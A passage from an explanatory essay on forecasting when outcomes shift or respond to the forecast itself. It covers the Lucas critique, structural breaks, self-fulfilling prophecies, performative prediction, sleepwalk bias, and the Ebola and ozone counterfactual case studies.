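With *ρ* = 0.5 and a shift from 2% to 6%, the bias is 0.5 × 4 = 2 percentage points. It is the same in every period, as these figures show for a case with no further random shocks.

| Period after the shift | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
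| 3 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 2 points |
| 4 | 3.75% | 5.75% | 2 points |
| Long run | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

The forecaster uses the latest inflation figure every time but assumes that inflation will move halfway back to a mean that no longer applies. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 5. The bias grows for more distant periods. For *h* periods ahead, it is (1 − *ρ*^*h*)(*μ*\* − *μ*), which is 3 points at two periods and almost 4 at five.

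Other breaks do less harm on average. If *ρ* changes but the mean stays the same, the error depends on how far inflation is from its mean. Since inflation is above the mean about as often as below it, these errors roughly cancel over time. David Hendry and Grayham Mizon therefore regard shifts in the mean as the most damaging breaks.

In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon fitted a model of this general type to the yearly growth of Japanese exports from 2000 to mid-2008, then forecast one month ahead at a time until June 2011. During the financial crisis, the forecasts were persistently too high while exports were falling and too low while they were recovering. Forecasters can correct for such a run of errors once they notice it, but by then they have made several.

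### Intrinsic and extrinsic unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic unpredictability. Intrinsic unpredictability is random variation in a known distribution that no available information can reduce, as with the roll of a fair die. A forecaster who faces only this kind can still estimate how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself changes in a way, and at a time, that nobody anticipated, as if somebody had secretly swapped the die. The forecaster's estimate of the likely error will then also be wrong, because it was based on the old distribution.

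A single surprising outcome may not reveal whether the distribution has changed, because some distributions occasionally produce extreme values. Later outcomes are more informative. Hendry (2011) explained that an extreme draw from an unchanged distribution is unlikely to come twice in a row, whereas after a shift in the mean, outcomes cluster around the new mean. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a value at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, so the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000 if the draws are independent.

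Such shifts are common over long periods. UK unemployment since 1860 falls into four eras with clearly different averages, according to VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research. Unemployment was much higher between the world wars than before 1914, historically low from the Second World War until 1979, and higher and more persistent after that. Sometimes the changes in a quantity are steadier than its level. The average age at death in rich countries has risen from about 40 to about 80, but Hendry and Mizon describe the pace since around 1860 as remarkably constant, apart from the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed.

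These shifts undermine a standard result in statistics. The conditional expectation is the average outcome given what the forecaster knows, and textbooks describe it as the best forecast because no other forecast has a smaller expected squared error. Hendry and Mizon point out that the proof assumes that the distribution stays the same. A forecaster today can only take the average over today's distribution, with mean *μ*, whereas the outcome will come from tomorrow's, with mean *μ*\*. If *σ*² is the variance of tomorrow's distribution, any forecast *f* has

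expected squared error = *σ*² + (*μ*\* − *f*)²

The expected squared error is smallest when the forecast *f* equals the new mean *μ*\*, which nobody knows yet. Forecasting the old mean *μ* adds (*μ*\* − *μ*)² to the error. After the shift, even a method as crude as repeating the latest outcome can do better. If outcomes are independent, its expected squared error is 2*σ*², which is lower than the error from forecasting the old mean whenever the mean has moved by more than one standard deviation.

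Forecasters can often explain a shift afterwards even though they could not have forecast it. Oil prices, for example, help explain past inflation, and a model that includes them will fit the data better. But Hendry and Mizon note that oil prices are at least as hard to forecast as inflation, so adding them may not improve forecasts of inflation.

Extrinsic unpredictability is also a problem for the usual answer to Lucas's critique. Many economists responded by building models from household preferences and firms' technology, which they hoped would not depend on policy. The people in these models generally form their expectations by averaging over a distribution that they know. Hendry and Mizon doubt that real people are any better than professional economists at foreseeing a break, or at identifying its type from one or two observations. VoxEU shows with artificial data that quite different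 changes to a two-equation model can produce almost the same V-shaped slump. It also notes that the Bank of England's main model broke down in the financial crisis, and concludes that the mathematical basis of such models fails whenever distributions shift substantially.

That conclusion is convincing for models in which everyone understands a new situation immediately, but it applies less when people start out unsure and learn from what they see.

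### Interventions too small to change expectations

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) examines when the Lucas critique matters, using a model in which people learn about policy. The central bank switches at random between slow money growth, which lasts 30 years on average, and fast money growth, which lasts 10. The public sees how fast money is growing but not which policy is in force, so it updates its beliefs each month using Bayes' rule. An unusual monetary decision then has two effects. The direct effect is what happens if people still believe the existing policy is in force. The expectations-formation effect comes from people concluding that the policy has changed. A model estimated from past data misses this second effect.

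Leeper and Zha measure the direct effect in units of its normal historical variation. They call an intervention modest if the result is well below about two standard deviations, because people then have little reason to suspect a new policy. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each month's surprise has the same lasting effect on prices. Then *n* surprises of size *a*, measured in standard deviations of a single month's surprise, add up to *na*, while the normal variation over *n* months is √*n*. Their measure is therefore

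*na*/√*n* = *a*√*n*

A surprise of half a standard deviation, repeated for 16 months, scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and is no longer modest. A single surprise three times as large scores 1.5 in its own month and about 0.4 over the 16 months. In Leeper and Zha's simulations, too, a small but persistent intervention was more likely to upset the old relations than a large but brief one.

They also applied the measure to a statistical model of the US economy after the Second World War, and found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest. Some of these still changed the forecasts enough to matter for policy. The critique therefore leaves room for useful conditional forecasts of ordinary decisions, which would not include raising inflation from 2% to 6% and keeping it there.

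However, the public in the model learns only from what the central bank does, and knows in advance which two policies are possible and how often each occurs. A real central bank can announce a new policy before acting on it, and people may change their expectations at once, even if the first step is small. It can also adopt a policy that nobody had thought of. In either case, the measure could classify the first step as modest and give false reassurance.

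### How often has the critique mattered?

Lucas supported his argument with theory and illustrative calculations, which don't establish whether the effect is large in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his paper and classified the evidence each one presented. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also tested it on UK money demand by checking whether the relation stayed constant when the behaviour of its explanatory variables changed. The relation passed the test, and they report similar results from numerous other studies of other economic relations.

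Keynesian economists were already replying this way in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, they rejected the critique as a general principle with no relevance to practical modelling.

This evidence is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it uses past relations. But it can only cover policy changes that have already happened, and Haavelmo's distinction between autonomy and a good record implies that a relation that survived several small policy changes may still fail under a much larger one. The demand for money may also depend less than investment does on what people expect the government to do. The finding is also consistent with Hendry and Mizon's claim that breaks are common, since most breaks could have causes other than people adapting to policy.

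### Forecasting the effects of announced policies

Researchers have recently tried to forecast the effects of larger policy changes without specifying how everyone in the economy makes decisions. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compare two approaches. In the older one, the economist treats a new path of interest rates as a series of surprises and adds up the past effects of similar surprises. This requires the public to keep expecting the old policy even after being repeatedly surprised, so it suits only modest interventions over short periods.

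The newer approach, developed in 2023 by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters, deals with policies announced in advance. Researchers first find past news that changed the interest rates people expected at various future dates, and estimate how the economy responded. They then combine these responses in the proportions that reproduce the path of interest rates expected under the new policy. If people respond only to the path they expect, and not to the reason for it, the combined response is also the response to the new policy.

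That is an advance because the forecast accounts for changed expectations. The method still assumes that the economy responds in proportion to the size of the news, which is doubtful for very large changes. It also requires researchers to identify many separate kinds of news, but in practice they can identify only a few. Kitagawa and Martinalli used three, which fix the expected path at only some future dates.

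They applied both approaches to the Federal Reserve's choice of interest rates for the eight quarters from the start of 2006, using data up to the end of 2005. Under the surprise approach, the recommended rates were substantially higher than the actual ones, but reaching them would have taken large surprises for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that the public would have kept being surprised. Under the announcement approach, the answer depended heavily on how the economist handled uncertainty. Averaging over the plausible estimates led to moderate rate rises followed by cuts. Treating the best estimates as exact gave a path that differed in shape and direction from the one it gave under the surprise approach.

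Treating the estimates as exact also gave worse results in simulations. It typically fell short of the ideal policy by about three times as much as the averaging method did for announced policies, and by almost eight times as much for surprises. The simulations used a model fitted to US data, so these ratios reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters but not the possibility that the model is wrong. The eight quarters ended in December 2007, just before the worst of the financial crisis. Better estimates of how people had responded to past interest rate news would not have shown how they would respond when banks began to fail.

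## What happens when the forecast itself causes the intervention?

A forecast can change what people do. When forecasters predict a flood, a council may raise its dikes, and when they predict a recession, a central bank may cut interest rates. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reasoning, any forecast published with enough authority changes economic activity, and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

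### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and so many depositors believe it and withdraw their savings that the bank becomes insolvent and fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit.

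Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to expose because the outcome seems to confirm them. Merton's main example was white trade unionists in the United States who kept black workers out of their unions because they believed black workers were strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other ways to find a job, so thousands did break strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because strikebreaking by black workers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had admitted them.

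A self-defeating forecast is one whose publication makes the predicted outcome less likely. Merton, who later called this a "suicidal prophecy", discussed it in a 1936 paper on the unintended consequences of deliberate action. His example was Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer and poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so slowed the trend. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the more everyday example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which can become wrong when enough drivers follow it and cause a jam.

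### When can a published forecast be accurate?

Two papers published in 1954 answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may lead voters to switch to the predicted winner or the predicted loser. Let *p* be the published forecast and *R*(*p*) the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast is accurate if *R*(*p*) = *p*.

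At least one accurate forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a probability, the limits are 0 and 1. If *R*(*p*) is the event's probability after a forecast of *p* is published, the forecast is accurate when *R*(*p*) − *p* is zero. This difference can't be negative at *p* = 0, because *R*(0) can't be below 0, and it can't be positive at *p* = 1, because *R*(1) can't be above 1. Since the difference changes continuously, it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1.

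Suppose that a disaster has a 0.8 chance of happening if forecasters publish a probability of zero, and that people take more precautions the higher the published probability is:

*R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

Setting *R*(*p*) equal to *p* gives 1.6*p* = 0.8, so a forecast of 0.5 is accurate. A forecaster who ignores the response and publishes 0.8 will bring the chance down to 0.32 and look alarmist. If the same situation recurs every year and the forecaster publishes the chance that the previous forecast produced, the forecasts approach 0.5, alternating above and below it.

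| Year | Published forecast | Resulting chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Suppose instead that a government acts whenever the published probability is at least 0.5, and that its action cuts the chance of disaster from 0.8 to 0.1. If the forecaster publishes a number below 0.5, the chance stays at 0.8, and if the number is 0.5 or more, the chance falls to 0.1. No published number is accurate, even though the forecaster knows exactly how the government will respond.

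This problem may be less common than it looks, because forecasters rarely know exactly what forecast will make a government act. Suppose the forecaster thinks the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance of disaster, as the forecaster sees it, then falls steadily as *p* rises through that range, and a forecast of about 0.49 is accurate. But publishing a figure 0.02 higher would lower that chance by 0.07.

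A reader commenting on the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* defends the 1954 result similarly, arguing that quantities such as degrees of warming usually respond smoothly to forecasts. The exceptions include forecasts that must name a single winner and forecasts about someone who tries to prove them wrong, such as a friend who hears your guess at his half-marathon time.

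### What the forecaster has to know

An accurate forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the example above, if people respond only half as strongly, the function becomes 0.8 − 0.3*p*. The accurate forecast is then about 0.62, and if the forecaster publishes 0.5, the actual chance will be 0.65.

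A correct public forecast is also less certain to exist in more realistic models. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model has two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after getting them wrong. If there are enough hermits, these revisions tend to bring the group back to the same outcome, so a forecaster who could predict it privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how many people will believe the forecast. If everyone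 is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. The main difficulty in publicly forecasting a bank run is therefore knowing whether depositors will believe the forecast.

Forecasters may also have a reason to influence the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) examines how to reward experts when their forecasts affect events. In one of its models, the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose it moves halfway, and a bank has a 0.3 chance of failing before anyone publishes a forecast. An expert who publishes 0.3 leaves the chance at 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An expert who publishes 0 lowers the chance to 0.15, and the expected squared error is also 0.15, so the false forecast earns the better score. Here it helps the bank, but if the initial chance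 had been 0.7, the same scoring rule would have rewarded an expert for predicting certain failure and so making failure more likely.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers face this problem because organisations use models to make decisions about large numbers of people. For example, a bank's model may predict that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Later researchers have built on the paper's mathematical framework.

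A model has adjustable parameters, written *θ*. Researchers usually choose the *θ* that gives the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on data from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on which model is in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as *D*(*θ*). There are then two ways for a model to be the best:

- A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data gives the same model again.
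- An optimal model has the lowest loss when people judge every model on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50%. The stable model predicts 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts about 83%, but the coin lands heads only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The optimal model's prediction is too high, but it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

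Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning". A video website, for example, can learn what its visitors like, or it can steer them towards videos they will predictably watch. We can't tell from a low error rate alone how much of each the website has done.

In practice, an organisation that notices its model going wrong usually retrains it on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining will reach a single stable model if

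*ε* < *γ*/*β*

The three symbols have these meanings:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the least work it would take to turn one into the other, counting the amount of probability moved and how far it moves.
- *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A larger *γ* means that a given change in the data moves the best model less.
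- *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.

The condition follows from tracing one round of retraining. If the parameters change by a distance *d*, the data move by at most *εd*. This changes the slope of the loss by at most *βεd*, which moves the best parameters by at most *βεd*/*γ*. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. The yearly disaster forecasts in the table are scored by squared error, so *γ* and *β* are both 2. Since *ε* is 0.6, each forecast is 0.6 times as far from 0.5 as the one before.

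If *ε* is at least *γ*/*β*, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, much as a forecaster would if a government acted at a fixed threshold. No model is stable, but the optimal one forecasts one half and is always wrong by one half.

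Even when retraining settles, the result may be poor. If people respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models must be close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes an example in which, for *ε* between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*, retraining settles on the model with the greatest possible loss. The organisation would not discover this from its own data, because it can use them to test other models only on the behaviour that the current model has produced, not on the behaviour that those other models would produce.

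Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of credit scoring. They used real data on borrowers but assumed a formula for how applicants would change details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. The simulation therefore shows how retraining behaves at different values of *ε*, but not what value real borrowers would produce. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) later found that retraining on earlier datasets as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a wider range of problems, and often faster.

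### Research since 2025

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can handle sudden jumps in the response to a forecast if they choose their forecasts partly at random and accept calibration, a weaker standard of accuracy. Forecasts are calibrated when outcomes match them on average, including within chosen groups of cases.

The government that acts at 0.5 shows how this can work. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0.49 about 56% of the time and 0.50 the rest of the time. After a forecast of 0.49, the government does nothing and the chance of disaster is 0.8. After a forecast of 0.50, it acts and the chance falls to 0.1. The average forecast and the average chance of disaster are both about 0.49. Perdomo proved that forecasters can learn to do this from experience, without knowing the response in advance. With *n* past forecasts, the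 remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of forecasts roughly halves it.

This kind of calibration is not much use to the government. The forecasts of 0.49 and those of 0.50 are both badly wrong when checked separately. The algorithms that Perdomo uses avoid this problem only because they check accuracy with tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. The algorithms also need many similar events to learn from, so they can't be used for a disaster that can happen only once.

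Perdomo himself points out the more general weakness that perfectly calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a forecast of 50% gives an event a 50% chance of happening, and a forecast of 100% makes it certain. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though always saying 100% would make every forecast right.

Other recent work examines what forecasters can learn from data that their own forecasts have affected. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence intervals for this situation. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well a company can predict the behaviour of new users of an app from existing users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population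 does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until the company relies on it beyond its existing users. Rodemann and colleagues also prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

These papers contain little field measurement of how people respond to forecasts. Li and colleagues tested their method in numerical experiments. Rodemann and colleagues used real data on job-training places that officials had assigned with the help of predictions, but only to illustrate their mathematical limits. Measuring people's response would require giving a forecast to some people or places and withholding it from others. A job centre could do that, but a central bank can't show its inflation forecast to only half the economy. So for most national forecasts, researchers can only make an educated guess at the strength of the response, on which all these results depend.

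*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for a stable model. It argues that all applied machine learning affects what it predicts, and that institutions should respond by continually engaging with the consequences. This is good advice when people's reactions change over time, a case that Perdomo and colleagues' framework excludes by assuming that the same model always produces the same data. But an institution that keeps revising its forecasts still needs to know whether the revisions are helping, because each correction can make the next forecast worse if people respond strongly enough.

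### Sleepwalk bias

People who forecast disasters may not account for the response their own warnings provoke. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a bad outcome, as if everyone would sleepwalk into it. His examples include predictions of resource shortages and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

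This bias inflates the probability of no intervention in the formula for an unconditional forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 0.8 chance of happening without a response and a 0.1 chance with one. If the chance of a response is 0.7, the overall chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a response is only 0.2 will put it at 0.66, more than twice as high, despite being right about how dangerous the threat is.

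Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and people fail to distinguish warnings, which are conditional on nobody acting, from unconditional predictions. He adds that this confusion may help the forecaster. "Disaster is likely" alarms people more than "disaster will follow if nobody acts", because everyone knows that there will be some response.

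*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate scientists, who tend to sound more cautious in their papers than in the popular media. According to the post, they worry that people would feel less need to cut emissions if public forecasts allowed for future cuts. The warnings behind recent calls to slow AI development could likewise be right about what would happen without a response while overstating the overall risk.

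But people often ignore warnings. They kept depleting major fisheries and burning fossil fuels long after scientists had warned them of the consequences. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the reason may be luck or a mistaken forecast. Schubert offers only examples, and a list of averted disasters can't establish that the bias exists. Researchers would need a representative sample of warnings, with the predicted and actual response to each.

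He accepts, however, that people sometimes do sleepwalk into disasters, especially when they can't see the danger in time or lack the means to act, and he thinks forecasters pay too little attention to these differences between cases. He regards the bias as one reason to be less pessimistic about existential risks, though other reasons might outweigh it, and he warns against using it as an excuse to do less about them. It seems right, then, for forecasters to estimate the response to each threat separately rather than take a fixed amount off every alarming forecast.

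### Should people judge a warning by its accuracy or its use?

Judging warnings only by their accuracy can reward forecasters for being unhelpful. In the earlier example of a government that acts at 0.5, a forecaster who publishes 0.8 prompts it to act, which cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1 and gives the forecaster an expected squared error of 0.58. A forecaster who publishes 0.4 has a lower expected squared error, 0.32, but the government does nothing and the chance of disaster stays at 0.8.

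Judging forecasts only by their usefulness can justify exaggeration. Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.8 − 0.6*p*, where *p* is the published probability. Publishing the accurate figure of 0.5 leaves the chance at 0.5, while publishing 1 lowers it to 0.2. If the precautions are cheap, the exaggeration seems to benefit the public, but it works only as long as people believe it. If repeated false alarms halve their response, publishing 1 will leave the chance of disaster at 0.5, the same as with the accurate forecast when people still trusted the figures.

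*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing conditional forecasts instead. In the government's case, the forecaster would say that the chance of disaster is 0.8 if the government doesn't act and 0.1 if it does. Both figures can be accurate whatever the government decides, and the difference between them shows how much acting would reduce the risk. The 2014 projection of how Ebola would spread without further intervention was a forecast of this kind. People can judge conditional forecasts by their accuracy, and the decision to publicise them by whether it led to worthwhile action.

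Publishing separate forecasts for action and inaction is better than publishing a single number, but nobody can observe both outcomes. If the government acts and no disaster follows, the forecaster can always claim that the action prevented it. Checking that claim takes separate evidence, such as a comparison with places that faced the same threat and did nothing. Residents deciding whether to move away still need an unconditional forecast, which depends on how likely the government is to act. If the forecaster publishes a high probability of action, officials may leave the work to someone else.

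## What do past forecasts overtaken by action show?

To check a forecaster's claim that people prevented a predicted disaster, we have to divide the forecast's error into two parts. Condition error arises because the forecast's stated conditions did not hold. Model error is the error that would have remained even if the forecaster had known the actual conditions in advance.

Suppose a model gives the forecast *M*(*c*) under circumstances *c*. The forecaster assumed *c*₀, the actual circumstances turned out to be *c*₁, and the outcome was *Y*. Then

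*M*(*c*₀) − *Y* = [*M*(*c*₀) − *M*(*c*₁)] + [*M*(*c*₁) − *Y*]

The first bracket is the condition error and the second is the model error. Both can be measured by re-running the original model with the actual circumstances, as Bank of England staff did with their inflation forecasts and researchers did with early climate models. Reason's *Worst-Case 'Climate Porn' Is Counterproductive to Addressing Real Climate Change* reports that the climate models predicted three decades of global temperatures fairly well when given the actual emissions, which suggests that the physics was broadly right.

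A re-run can compare *M*(*c*₁) with what happened, but not *M*(*c*₀), because *c*₀ never happened. Suppose an outbreak is causing 10 cases a week, health workers step in, and a month later there are still 10 cases a week. One model implies that without them weekly cases would have doubled three times, to 80, and another that they would have doubled once, to 20. Both models also imply that the health workers stopped all growth, so both match the outcome exactly and have no measurable model error. But the health workers prevented 70 cases a week according to the first model and 10 according to the second. Choosing between the models requires other evidence, and the amount available varies greatly from case to case.

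### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, in which Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. They explicitly assumed no additional interventions and no changes in community behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials. They also said that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, and that the high figures would become very unlikely as governments carried out the measures they had just promised.

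In Meltzer and colleagues' model, patients stay infectious for six days. A patient at home without isolation infects 0.3 people a day, or about 1.8 in total. A patient in a treatment unit, or in a community setting with safe burial, infects fewer than 0.2. The scenario for Liberia started with 18% of patients in these safer settings, so the average patient infected about 1.5 people and the epidemic grew. With 70% in safer settings, the average would fall to about 0.65 and the epidemic would shrink.

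Governments and aid agencies then opened treatment units and community care centres, distributed home care kits and taught people how to bury the dead safely. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the original forecast with the cases reported by 27 December 2014.

| Country | Forecast without new measures | Reported cases | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
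| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.8 |

By July 2015, laboratories had confirmed about 13,800 cases in the two countries, according to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*. The World Health Organization's final count, which includes probable and suspected cases, was about 24,800.

Unreported cases can't explain the gap in Liberia. The forecast of 226,000 was for reported cases, and CDC thought at the time that the true number was 2.5 times as high. For the forecast to have been right, that multiple would have had to rise to about 70. CDC instead thought reporting had improved, and lowered its correction factor for Liberia to 1.5.

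CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the lower numbers to what people had done since August to slow the disease. This explanation has some support, since isolating infectious patients clearly reduces transmission. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) tried to measure the effect in Liberia. The original model had implied about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October, but there were 6,525. Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases between 23 September and 31 October, about a seventh of the gap. Community care and changes in behaviour could account for much of the rest. But their estimate used the same model as the forecast, so if the model exaggerated how fast Ebola would spread without treatment units, it also exaggerated how many cases the units prevented.

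The main criticism of the forecast is that growth in Liberia was already slowing before most of the new measures could have worked. *Evaluating Subcriticality* puts the peak in confirmed cases in the first week of September, nearly three weeks before CDC published its forecast. CDC's broader count, which includes suspected cases, peaked in mid-September at about 600 a week but did not clearly decline until mid-October.

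CDC's own scenario for a successful response is the strongest evidence for this criticism. CDC projected that Liberia would still peak at 1,335 cases a day if health workers began moving patients into treatment units on 23 September and reached 70% of them by late December. The actual peak was about 86 a day. Unless patients were isolated far sooner than the scenario assumed, the forecast was much too high even for a response like the one governments were planning.

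Researchers disagreed about when transmission declined. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV)*, found no decline in Liberia by the end of August. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimated that each patient was still infecting more than 2.3 others until mid-October, which is hard to reconcile with weekly counts that had stopped rising a month earlier. In November, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, were still reporting that models gave different answers for Liberia.

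An early slowdown also has two possible explanations. Frightened people may have started avoiding the sick and the dead of their own accord, which would be condition error because CDC had assumed no change in behaviour. Or the epidemic may have been running out of people to infect in the households and communities it had reached, which would be model error. *A Three-Scale Network Model for the Early Growth Dynamics* simulates an outbreak of this kind, in which cases grow exponentially for a while and then only linearly, without anyone intervening.

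Before publishing, CDC had checked its model against only about two weeks of reported cases. For Liberia, the model was 8.8% too high after 11 days. If that error had compounded at the same rate until 27 December, the forecast would have been about 2.5 times too high, far less than 28 times. But such a short test can't detect a slowdown that hasn't begun. Over the full four months, doubling every 15 days rather than every 20 produces four times as many cases.

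In Sierra Leone, the same model erred in the other direction. The country had about 24% more cases than CDC had forecast for a scenario without intervention, even though people did intervene. If the measures prevented any cases, the forecast for that scenario was too low by more than this. So there was model error in both countries, and nobody has established how much of the gap in Liberia it explains.

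The forecast may also have been self-defeating. *Ebola in West Africa*, CDC's account of its own role, describes the model as key to speeding up and enlarging the international response. The forecast could have helped to end the epidemic sooner in Liberia and to contain it in Sierra Leone, where confirmed cases peaked only in late November, but it can't have caused the slowdown in Liberia that began before it was published.

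### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFC production, and they later agreed to phase it out almost completely.

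Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a "world avoided" in which governments never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. The model combined atmospheric chemistry with changes in winds and sunlight. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed roughly constant until about 2053, then collapsed to near zero within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

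Actual ozone levels are only a few per cent below those of 1980. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected them to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

Newman and colleagues worked more than 20 years after the Protocol, so their study is a reconstruction of what would have happened without it, not a forecast that people then acted on. Its value depends on how much of it researchers can check, and they can check a good deal. Laboratory experiments measure how fast chlorine destroys ozone, and satellites and ground stations measure both gases in the atmosphere. Researchers can also run the model with actual emissions and compare the result with observed ozone. NASA's *What Would have Happened to the Ozone Layer* shows such a "projected" case beside the world avoided. Even the simulated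 tropical collapse comes from a type of chemical reaction that already produces the Antarctic ozone hole every spring.

These checks are much stronger than any available for Ebola in Liberia, because the reactions work the same way whatever governments decide. In Haavelmo's terms, they have a high degree of autonomy. But CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and All-geo's *It's official* points out that the simulation leaves out their warming effect on the sea surface, as well as the chemical effects of extra ultraviolet radiation lower in the atmosphere. The chlorine levels late in the simulation are also far above any that scientists have observed, so the model could be wrong there without anyone knowing.

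The assumption about emissions is much harder to check. Growth of 3% a year would have increased production tenfold between 1987 and 2065, whereas growth of 1% would have roughly doubled it. The 3% path assumes that people would have kept making more CFCs every year while the ozone layer visibly disappeared and skin cancer became more common. Consumers had begun avoiding CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and several governments had banned them before the Protocol. Without that treaty, countries would probably have agreed on another one or imposed their own bans.

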